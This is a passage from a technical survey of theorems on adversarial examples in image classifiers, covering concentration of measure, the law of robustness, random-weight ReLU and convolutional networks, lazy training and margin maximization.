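Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the argument works for any concentrated space, meaning one where most points are close to any set that contains half of them. They first show that if the error set is not too small, more than half of the points must be near it. Otherwise, at least half of the points would be far from the errors, which concentration rules out. They then apply concentration again to the points near the errors, which shows that almost all the other points are near an error too.

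Many distributions are concentrated, including high-dimensional Gaussians and, when distance is the number of coordinates changed, any distribution with independent coordinates. For 3,072 independent coordinates and an error rate of 1%, the inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that changing 128 coordinates, about 4%, is enough to turn half of all inputs into errors. Pixels are far from independent, however, and they left open whether natural images form a concentrated space.

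*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* drops the assumption that the classifier makes errors. It covers data in a cube, with pixels between 0 and 1, and any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. A random point of that class is either misclassified or within l2 distance $\varepsilon$ of a different label with probability at least

$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

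where $U$ is the highest density of the class, relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. If the class is uniform, $U$ is 1, and a perturbation of length 1 works for 99.97% of points, though the cube's diagonal is 55 long in 3,072 dimensions.

$U$ grows extremely fast as a class becomes more concentrated. If a class fills a cube with sides of 0.9, its density is $0.9^{-3072}$, or about $10^{140}$. The guarantee then covers half of the class only at $\varepsilon \approx 7.1$, four times the length of an 8/255 change to every pixel. Real image classes are far more concentrated than this. Even for uniform data, the bound is weak in the l-infinity norm, because a classifier that splits the unit cube in half at $x_1 = 0.5$ has only about 6% of points within 8/255 of its boundary.

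The same paper argues that high dimension alone doesn't make networks vulnerable. It proves that enlarging MNIST digits by copying each pixel leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. Networks with standard training still became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained ones followed the theory. This agrees with the enlargement experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and points to training as the cause. But with or without adversarial training, networks were much more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST digits enlarged to nearly the same dimension. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which lowers $U$.

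Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start instead from a generator, a function that turns a list of $k$ random normal numbers into an image. Suppose that moving the list by some distance moves the image by at most $L$ times as much, and that no class has more than half of the probability. Then, for any classifier, the share of images whose label some perturbation of length $\eta$ or less can change is at least

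$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2} \; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

At $\eta = 2L$, this is 83%. If the images are about as long as the lists, their typical length is $\sqrt{k}$, so for large $k$ and moderate $L$ the perturbation is small compared with the image. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share adversarial perturbations for most images, which is one possible reason for transfer.

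They estimated the bound for CIFAR-10 using a trained generator with $k = 100$, and compared it with real networks. The last column below gives the perturbation size, as a fraction of the image's length, that is enough to fool a quarter of the images:

| Classifier | Error rate | Relative perturbation size |
|---|---|---|
| upper limit for any classifier | – | 0.10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.00020 |
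| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0020 |

The networks with standard training were more than 400 times less robust than the limit allows. Part of the gap may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness, but the gap is so large that most of the vulnerability remains unexplained. Adversarial training made the networks ten times more robust, which was still far below the limit.

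The theorems also define adversarial examples differently. Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues count only points that the classifier gets wrong. The cube and generator theorems count any change in the classifier's label, even when the true class changes too, so they also apply to a perfect classifier or a person. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, no smooth generator with a very large $k$ can describe natural images.

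### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked for the same geometry around individual images. If the decision boundary is flat and the classifier gets 1% of copies of an image wrong when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ is added to each pixel, the boundary must be $2.33s$ from the original image. For $s = 0.1$, that distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of an image with 3072 pixel values is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$ away, about 24 times as far.

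This also explains why random noise of the same length as an adversarial perturbation does no harm. Noise with a typical length of 0.23 has a standard deviation of 0.0042 per pixel, so a flat boundary at distance 0.23 is 55 standard deviations away.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the relationship on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

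The prediction can also overestimate the distance an attack needs. In one ImageNet example, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image at $s = 0.08$ as a miniature poodle, which implies a distance of 0.246 to that class. An attack aimed at the poodle class succeeded at a distance of 0.189, but one that could aim for any class succeeded at 0.024.

For the original image, the relationship has therefore been measured but not proved. For the noisy copies, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if 1% of them are misclassified, at least half lie within $2.33s$ of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this limit.

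These results link adversarial examples to a more ordinary weakness, since image networks are also worse than people at recognizing noisy pictures. But the results don't explain why networks make errors in noise. Either weakness could cause the other, or training could cause both by putting the decision boundary too close to the data.

### Real classes are separated and concentrated

The main objection to the geometric theorems is that real image classes don't meet their assumptions. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other in the l-infinity norm:

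| Dataset | Closest pair of training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes | Usual perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they left out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In every row, images of different classes are more than twice the usual perturbation size apart, so their perturbation ranges don't overlap.

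They then proved that separated classes always have a robust classifier. Let every point of one class be at least $2r$ from every point of the other, and define the score as

$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, \text{class} -1) - \text{dist}(x, \text{class} +1)}{2r}$$

At a point of class +1, the second distance is zero and the first is at least $2r$, so the score is at least 1. A perturbation of size $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so it lowers the score by at most 1 and can't make it negative. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times 8/255. Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict, whereas Tsipras and colleagues had inferred from a simple model that they do.

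The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. The score uses distances to the complete classes, including images nobody has collected, and finite samples can be far apart even when the classes overlap. For example, if both classes were uniform noise in 3,072 dimensions, no classifier could tell them apart. But any two samples would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in some pixel, so 50,000 of them would look extremely well separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their data can't settle whether the complete classes are separated, but argued that close pairs must at least be rare.

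Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that if a robust classifier exists for the complete data distribution, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a very small volume. This is because trimming a thin layer off the edge of a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume, and the robustly classified points are those that remain after the trimming. For CIFAR-10 images and an l2 perturbation of 1.74, their bound implies that the remaining part has at most $e^{-96}$, or about $10^{-42}$, of the volume of the region with that label.

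Conversely, a robust classifier exists if each class has nearly all its probability in its own small set and these sets are far enough apart. Pal and colleagues gave an example on the sphere. One class lies in a cap of radius 0.1 around a point $P$, with distances from $P$ spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere. Only a tenth of the first class is within 0.01 of the cap's rim, whereas nearly all of it would be close to the rim if it were spread uniformly over the cap. A flat cut along the rim is therefore robust for most points of both classes. The density near $P$ is unbounded, so the guarantee in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* gives no useful bound here.

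Natural images appear to be concentrated enough. Besides the effective dimension of about 10 for CIFAR-10 classes, Salvatore and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways in which the images vary) of about 20, although their method tends to underestimate it. A 20-dimensional set has no volume in a 3,072-dimensional space. Such a low dimension also makes the cap argument much weaker. If a class were spread evenly over a sphere in 20 dimensions, an error rate of 1% would put half of its points within about half the radius ($2.33/\sqrt{20}$) of an error, which is not a small perturbation.

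So the concentration theorems probably don't make adversarial examples inevitable for real images, and human vision is further evidence that they don't. But proving that a robust classifier exists doesn't provide a way to find it, and Vardi and colleagues showed that training can fail to find robust networks even when they exist.

### The law of robustness

A robust classifier may also need a larger network. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest rate at which its value changes with distance. If a network has a score of at least 1 at some input and a Lipschitz constant of $L$, the decision boundary is at least $1/L$ away. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a lower limit on this constant for a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions:

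$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\eta}{\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The sign $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to constants and logarithmic factors." The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the labels given the inputs, and $\eta$ is how far the training error falls below $\sigma^2$. Fitting $n$ points takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a bounded slope takes about $nd$.

In outline, the proof starts with training points labelled +1 or −1 at random and one function with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before seeing the data. Concentration makes this function nearly constant over most of the space, so it can be near +1 on a large set or near −1 on a large set, but not both. The probability that it matches all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters of bounded size behaves roughly like a collection of $e^p$ different functions. One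 of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging gives the law.

For CIFAR-10, $nd = 50{,}000 \times 3{,}072$, or about 154 million. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for several model sizes, both for the full dimension and for an effective dimension of 20:

| Parameters | $d = 3{,}072$ | $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 4.5 |
| 1 million | 12 | 1.0 |
| 36.5 million | 2.1 | 0.17 |
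| 154 million | 1.0 | 0.08 |

A WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters. The law assumes inputs with a length of about 1, so a Lipschitz constant of 2.1 would leave the boundary almost half an input length away. The network's robust accuracy of 0.0% must therefore have another cause. The hidden constants weaken the law further. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit but unoptimized constants, in which the factor in front of the square root is at most 1/512. With that factor, the law requires a Lipschitz constant of only about 0.1 even for the smallest model in the table.

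The noise assumption also fits image data poorly, because people rarely disagree about the label of a clear photograph. Without noise, even a small model might contain a smooth function that labels everything correctly, so no such law could hold. Bubeck and Sellke suggested treating the hard part of the task, the few percent that good models get wrong, as the noise. The law does not apply to a model whose training ends before it fits this part.

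A more basic problem with using the law to explain adversarial examples is that the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, so one steep spot is enough to make it large. Bubeck and Sellke noted that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., 2026) instead bounds the average distance to the decision boundary. In Peter's summary, that distance is at most of order $p/(n\sqrt{d})$ for a classifier that fits $n$ samples and comes from a finite collection of about $e^p$ functions, with $p \ge n$.

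The law does better at explaining why small networks are hard to make robust. Bubeck and Sellke compared it with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For an assumed effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. They called the comparison highly speculative, but counting one parameter per training example would predict only tens of thousands of parameters.

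Bubeck and Sellke's law requires weights of bounded size, and they showed that some three-layer networks with unbounded weights violate it. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size. Up to a logarithmic factor, a network with $m$ hidden units needs a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{n/m}$. The proof relies on piecewise linearity. At a typical point where one unit switches on, no other unit switches, so nothing cancels the jump in the gradient. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't have a gradient jump larger than $2L$, which limits how much each unit can contribute. On CIFAR-10, keeping the Lipschitz constant at order 1 would take on the order of 50,000 hidden units.

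Peter extended the law to several other settings, including data with heavier tails and training examples that depend on one another. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that Das and colleagues had already extended it from squared error to common classification losses.

The bound is much weaker without the assumption that the data are concentrated. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for any bounded data, whatever the number of parameters. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, or 1.7 if the dimension is 20. Having enough parameters also doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites a result of Bombari and colleagues that random-feature models, which train only their last layer, are non-robust at every size.

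### Limits on data and computation

Learning a robust classifier can take more examples than learning an accurate one. Suppose each example has 3,072 independent inputs, each with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier uses the average of the training examples as its weights, after flipping the signs of those from class −1. With a single training example, the weights are mostly noise, but the weak signal in each weight adds up across the inputs, and the classifier gets about 98% of new examples right. An attacker who can change each input by 0.5 exploits the noise in all 3,072 weights and reduces the classifier's accuracy to about 1%. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise enough to raise accuracy under the same attack above 99%.

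Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that this is a general limit for such data, not a flaw of averaging. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, l-infinity robustness requires more examples than ordinary accuracy by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

Experiments on real images also point to a shortage of data. Yang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were much more robust on training images than on test images. Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap for two related methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalize. The top entry on RobustBench was trained on 300 million synthetic images, which is consistent with a shortage of data.

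But a shortage of data can't explain the failure of standard training. The original adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues achieves considerable robustness with the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set, while standard training on the same images achieves none. Lack of data better explains the errors that remain after adversarial training.

The obstacle could also be computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved in 2018 that if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify it, given unlimited computing time. This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, since "relatively few" allows an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Bubeck and colleagues also constructed a task that a simple linear classifier learns easily, but for which no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier if it uses the data only through approximate averages. This restriction covers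 a broad class of algorithms, and gradient descent largely fits it. The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that natural images are hard in the same way. Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as standard training, not exponentially more, so this kind of hardness can't explain why standard training stays at 0.0%.

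## Theorems about networks with random weights

Unlike the theorems about data, which cover every kind of classifier, another group of theorems covers only neural networks. They show that in almost all networks with random weights, a small change to nearly any input reverses the sign of the score.

### Why theorists study random weights

Training usually starts from random weights, so a theorem about them describes the network before gradient descent changes it. It also describes most possible weight settings. If nearly all of them make a network fragile, fragility needs no special cause, and the question is how some networks avoid it. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, concluded that one should expect adversarial examples unless something restricts the weights or inputs. Their theorem applies to any data, including data from tasks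 for which a robust classifier exists. They considered these tasks the most interesting because people solve them without being fooled by small perturbations.

The theorems apply to a single fixed input and randomly drawn weights, but the conclusion extends to whole datasets. Suppose that for each input, only 1% of random networks resist small perturbations. The average network then resists them on 1% of the dataset, so at most a tenth of networks can do so on more than 10% of it.

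A network with random weights gets labels right only by luck. The theorems therefore ignore the true labels and count any change of sign.

### The three-step proof

The simplest random network is a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x$ whose $d$ weights are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$. Let $x$ have length $\sqrt{d}$, so that its coordinates are about 1 in size. The score is then normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the gradient, $w$, has a length of about 1. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|f(x)|/\|w\|$, so its median is about 0.67, the median absolute value of a standard normal variable. For $d = 3{,}072$, the input has a length of about 55. In general, the distance is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, because a random direction such as that of $w$ is almost perpendicular to $x$ in high dimension.

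For a CIFAR-10 image with an l2 length of 28, the typical distance would be 0.34. Changing every pixel by 8/255 moves the image five times as far.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that no general theorem can promise a distance much shorter than $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a linear score, the distance formula is exact, and the distance is less than a tenth of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ only if the score is within about 0.1 of zero, which is true for about 8% of weight settings.

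With hidden layers, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the proof has to limit that change. Daniely and Mehalel's version needs two positive constants, $a$ and $C$, for which three bounds hold with high probability:

1. The score is small: $|f(x)| \le a$.
2. The gradient is not small: $\|\nabla f(x)\| \ge C$.
3. The gradient is stable: $\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le C/3$ for every $x'$ within distance $2a/C$ of $x$.

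Suppose the score is positive, and move the input a distance of $2a/C$ straight against the gradient. All along the way, the score falls at a rate of at least $C - C/3 = 2C/3$. The total fall is at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

The score started at $a$ or less, so it ends at $-a/3$ or less. If the score starts negative, a step of the same length along the gradient makes it positive. With $\|x\| = \sqrt{d}$ and the usual scaling of the weights, $a$ and $C$ don't depend on $d$, so the step has a constant length, of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$.

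For ReLU networks, the bounds on the score and the gradient follow almost directly from the linear case. If the units have no added constants, the score equals $\nabla f(x) \cdot x$. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, at a fixed input, the gradient of a random ReLU network has the same distribution as if a coin toss decided whether each unit was on or off. The gradient's direction is therefore uniformly random at any depth, and the distance formula gives the same typical value as for a linear score. The hard part is showing that the gradient is stable.

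### From shrinking layers to convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham wanted an l2 counterpart to the result of Shamir and colleagues because the attack in that result may have to change a few coordinates by a lot. For example, if a linear score is at least 1 and no weight is larger than $1/\sqrt{3072}$, an attacker who changes only 11 inputs must change one of them by at least 5 to make the score negative, even if inputs normally lie between −1 and 1. Daniely and Schacham proved their theorem for ReLU networks whose layers rapidly decrease in width, and conjectured that neither this decrease nor full connections between layers were necessary.

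Later papers removed most of these restrictions. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues allowed wide hidden layers in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), and Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to deeper networks. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022). Daniely covered convolutional networks in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), and Daniely and Mehalel then reduced the distance from an input to its adversarial example in these networks to the optimal order.

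| Theorem | Network | Condition on widths | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | gradient flow on the input |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, ReLU or smooth | for ReLU, from about $d \log^2 d$ to $e^{d^{0.24}}$ hidden units | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | the smallest at least a power of the logarithm of the largest | one gradient step |
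| Montanari and Wu | almost any activation, fixed depth | none, except that all widths grow with $d$ | one gradient step |
| Daniely | convolutional, ReLU at fixed depth | more channels than the logarithm of the input size | none given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth, fixed depth | channels must not increase much between layers | one gradient step |

Daniely and Schacham's attack follows the gradient continuously, so it succeeds as long as the gradient never becomes too short, even if its direction changes. When a unit switches off, the next layer loses one column of its weight matrix. They proved that if each layer is sufficiently narrower than the one before, a random matrix can lose most of its columns and still reach every direction in the next layer. Within the distance they consider, only about $\log d$ of the clearly active units can switch off in each layer, so the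 gradient stays long enough.

### How the proofs deal with ReLU switches

Bubeck and colleagues needed the gradient to stay nearly constant so that one step would flip the sign of the network's output. With a smooth activation function, the curvature of a random two-layer network is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, so a step of constant length barely changes the gradient. A ReLU network has no such curvature bound because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches, but each jump is small and few units switch.

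A hidden unit switches on or off when the input crosses the hyperplane perpendicular to its weight vector. If the input has length 55, a step of length 1 changes its direction by at most about 1/55 of a radian. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two directions with probability equal to the angle between them divided by $\pi$. That probability is about 0.6% here, so in a network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, about 57 units switch. Each switch adds or removes a vector of length 0.01 in a random direction, so together they change the gradient by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{57} \approx 0.075$. The gradient is the sum of about 5,000 such vectors and has length 0.71, so it changes by about 11%, well within the limit of one third.

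This estimate assumes a step that doesn't depend on the weights, but the proof has to cover every point within reach, including points where many units are about to switch. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ hyperplanes generally meet at a point, so a tiny move near that point can switch $d$ units at once. Bubeck and colleagues laid a very fine grid over the region and bounded the gradient at each grid point. They then showed that moving from a grid point to anywhere in its immediate surroundings switches at most $4d$ units. Switching that many units has little effect on the gradient if the network has many more than $4d$ units, which is why their ReLU theorem requires a minimum width.

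Bartlett and colleagues extended this approach to several layers. They bounded the change in the gradient over a step $v$ by $\epsilon + \phi(\|v\|)$, where $\phi$ increases with the step's length. The constant $\epsilon$ allows for the jumps and shrinks as the network gets wider. To prove the bound, they wrote the change as a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the product of the effect of the input on that layer, the units that switch there, and the effect of that layer on the score.

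Bartlett and colleagues started a new, smaller grid at each layer narrower than all the earlier ones, because a grid over all $d$ input dimensions would have too many points for the bounds in later layers. The grid can be smaller because the set of points reachable after a narrow layer has at most as many dimensions as that layer has units. After such a bottleneck, they adapted Daniely and Schacham's argument to layers of similar width and Bubeck and colleagues' argument to much wider layers.

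The required sizes are far from realistic. With one hidden layer, the proof assumes that the smallest width is at least the 240th power of the logarithm of the largest, up to constants. If the largest width is 3,072, that is about $10^{217}$. The evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from experiments. Bubeck and colleagues took random networks with one to six hidden layers and searched along the gradient for a change of sign. With one hidden layer, the search succeeded for all 10,000 samples once the input dimension $d$ and the width both exceeded 50. The search range was generous, reaching about twice the length of the input at $d = 50$. Stronger evidence is that the step size and the gradient norm stayed roughly constant as $d$ grew, so the perturbation became smaller relative to the input.

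Bubeck and colleagues also noted that, for a random ReLU network, a single direction can be used to attack every input. This direction is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by that unit's output weight. About half the units are active at any input, so the direction is at an angle of about 45° to each input's gradient, and an attacker needs to step only about 1.4 times as far along it as along the gradient. Random weights are therefore enough to produce perturbations that are universal except for their sign, which depends on the sign of the score.

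### Depth and very wide layers

Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least $d^3$ layers of suitable width is likely to give nearly the same score to every input of a given length, so the score's sign never changes. This happens because each random ReLU layer brings inputs closer together in direction. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71° apart after one layer and about 60° after two. For CIFAR-10, $d^3$ is about 29 billion layers, so the result doesn't apply to real networks, and it leaves open the effect of moderate depth.

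Montanari and Wu pointed out that this example depends on the network giving every input the same sign. If a deep random network gives each sign to a sizeable fraction of inputs, concentration of measure guarantees that adversarial examples exist. But the score becomes rougher with depth, so a single gradient step may not find them.

Montanari and Wu's own proof doesn't use grids, so it needs no upper limit on width. They showed only that the score is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for a one-step attack. The gradient depends on the same random weights as the score, which complicates the proof. But in a two-layer network, which units are active at $x$ depends only on the part of each weight vector that lies along $x$, and the perpendicular part remains random and independent. Montanari and Wu used this to work out the joint distribution of the scores before and after the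 step. Their result holds even in the limit of infinite width, where the random network becomes a Gaussian process, a standard model of wide networks.

The scale of the input can matter for activations other than the ReLU. If every unit computes $\max(0, z - 1)$ and the input has a very small norm, all units output zero, and a small perturbation does not change the network's output.

### Convolutional networks

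A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so the entries of its full weight matrix are not independent. Daniely handled this using the symmetry of the first layer. The input is a list of vectors, one for each position, whose entries are the channels at that position. Applying one rotation to all these vectors has the same effect as rotating the first-layer weights, and Gaussian weights have the same distribution after a rotation. Drawing random weights is therefore equivalent to keeping the network fixed and rotating the input at random. If the network's output takes each sign on a substantial fraction of the rotated inputs, concentration of measure implies that nearly all of them are close both to inputs with positive output and to inputs with negative output.

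For odd activation functions, such as tanh, negating the input negates the score, so each sign gets an equal share of the inputs. Only the first layer has to be random in this case. The later layers can have any depth, width and weights if they are independent of the first. Training breaks this independence by fitting the layers to one another. For ReLU networks, Daniely proved that each sign very probably gets a share of at least $1/\log d$, which is enough at fixed depth.

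The result for odd activations has explicit constants. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, it guarantees that in 99% of random networks, some perturbation no longer than about 23% of the input's length changes the output's sign. For a linear score, the corresponding figure is 4.7%.

Daniely's bound can also be much larger than optimal for a convolutional network. In the worst case it is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ counts only the channels at one position. Suppose the first layer reads a CIFAR-10 image in separate blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, which makes 64 positions with 48 channels each. Ignoring constants, the bound is then 14% of the image's length, compared with 1.8% if $d$ counted all 3,072 numbers. The bound is much smaller for inputs with random entries, but many blocks in a photograph resemble one another, which is close to the worst case.

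Daniely and Mehalel proved the optimal order for the whole input, using a single gradient step that succeeds with probability at least 95%. They used a Fourier decomposition to split the large convolutional matrix into small blocks that act separately. Standard results on random matrices limit how much each block can stretch a signal. These limits, and the fact that no single entry of the gradient is large, keep the gradient stable.

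Their proof requires an activation function with a continuous second derivative. Smooth versions of the ReLU have one, but the ReLU itself doesn't, so the result for the ReLU remains a conjecture. They also assume that the number of channels is at least a constant multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions. That logarithm is about 7 for the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, so the theorem probably doesn't cover a first layer that reads three color channels pixel by pixel.

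### Networks that stay near their starting weights

A very wide network can fit its training data even if each weight barely changes, because many tiny changes add up. Theorists study this regime, called lazy training, because the network is then almost a linear function of its weights, which lets them prove that gradient descent fits the data and generalizes. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) that two-layer ReLU networks trained in this regime remain as vulnerable to adversarial examples as networks with random weights.

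The analysis assumes that inputs have length 1 and that each of the $m$ hidden units moves its weight vector by at most $C_0/\sqrt{m}$, where $C_0$ is a constant. This changes the unit's output by at most $C_0/\sqrt{m}$. The network's score is the sum of the $m$ outputs divided by $\sqrt{m}$, so it can change by up to $C_0$, which may be enough to learn a task. The score's gradient with respect to the input starts with a length of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and such small weight changes can't shorten it much. Since the score is still of constant size, a gradient step of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ flips its sign.

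For a given input, the theorem covers all weight settings in this range at once, so no training algorithm, including adversarial training, can find a robust network there. For any data distribution on the sphere, at least 90% of inputs are vulnerable, with high probability over the starting weights. The theorem requires at least about $d^{2.4}$ hidden units, or 9 million for MNIST images.

Wang and colleagues trained much narrower networks, with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They stopped training if any weight vector left the allowed range, but every network still had a test error below 1%. As they raised the image dimension $d$ from 25 to 784, the perturbation needed to flip a prediction shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

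They then trained networks against PGD and pulled the weights back into the allowed range after each update. With 1,000 units and $C_0 = 10$, robust accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly larger than $5/\sqrt{d}$, which is 18% of the input's length at $d = 784$. They also fixed the perturbation at 0.2 and varied the allowed range. Networks became completely robust to PGD when the weight vectors could move slightly more than $25/\sqrt{m}$, while much smaller ranges gave no robustness. For 1,000 units, $25/\sqrt{m}$ is 0.79, about 3% of the length of a typical weight vector. On this easy task, weights can therefore move far enough that the theorem no longer applies while staying close to their starting values in relative terms.

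Since standard and adversarial training both fail in the lazy regime, the theorem can't explain why their results differ so much in practice. It does show that a network can learn to classify accurately without losing the fragility it started with.

### The objection that trained weights are not random

Outside the lazy regime, the random-weight theorems don't apply after training, because the weights then depend on the data. The bound on the score is the easiest for training to break. In a random network, the score is small because the gradient is almost perpendicular to the input. Training raises the output margin, which it can do by turning the gradient toward the input. In a ReLU network without biases, if the angle between them were 60°, the estimated distance to the decision boundary would be half the length of the input.

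The bound on the gradient's change can also fail. The proof allows the gradient to change by at most a third of the bound on its length, but Sotoudeh and Thakur measured far larger changes in trained networks. So some trained networks are easy to fool even though, unlike random ones, they are not close to linear.

Direct comparisons of the distance to adversarial examples in trained and random networks give mixed results. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones on MNIST images scaled to a norm of 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt{d} = 1$. Gradient descent found adversarial examples at a distance of a few units for most of 1,000 images. The trained networks were somewhat more robust than a typical random network, but the distances were of a similar order of magnitude.

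On CIFAR-10, trained networks appear much more fragile than the random-weight theorems suggest. If the ten class scores were independent random linear functions, changes of 0.23% of an image's length would be enough to move about a quarter of the images across a decision boundary. For the networks with standard training that Fawzi and colleagues measured, changes about a tenth as large were enough. The comparison is rough, because those networks are deep and convolutional, but a tenfold difference suggests that standard training can make the initial fragility worse. Their adversarially trained network required changes nearly as large as the random functions would. Adversarial training also starts from random weights, so a fragile starting point doesn't by itself determine how fragile the trained network will be.

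## Theorems about trained ReLU networks and margin maximization

There are also theorems about the weights that training produces in networks with one hidden layer. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends toward some of them. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. On certain datasets, this bias leads to networks that misclassify slightly perturbed inputs, even though robust networks exist.

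### Where the weights end up

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by any $c > 0$ multiplies its score at every input by $c^L$, for some fixed $L$. The depth-2 ReLU network $f(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0, w_j \cdot x + b_j)$, which has no output bias, is homogeneous with $L = 2$. For example, doubling every $v_j$, $w_j$ and $b_j$ multiplies the score by four. ReLU networks of any depth are homogeneous if they have no biases, and $L$ is then the number of layers. This rescaling never changes the sign of a score, so the decision boundary of a homogeneous network depends only on the direction of $\theta$, the vector of all its parameters.

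The logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$ never reaches zero. Once a homogeneous network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further, so training makes the weights grow without limit. Their direction can still settle down. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that under gradient flow every limiting direction is that of a KKT point of the following problem:

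$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i$$

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for optimality but need not be optimal, even locally. The KKT result also left open the possibility that the weights never approach a single direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out by proving that the path of the rescaled weights has finite length.

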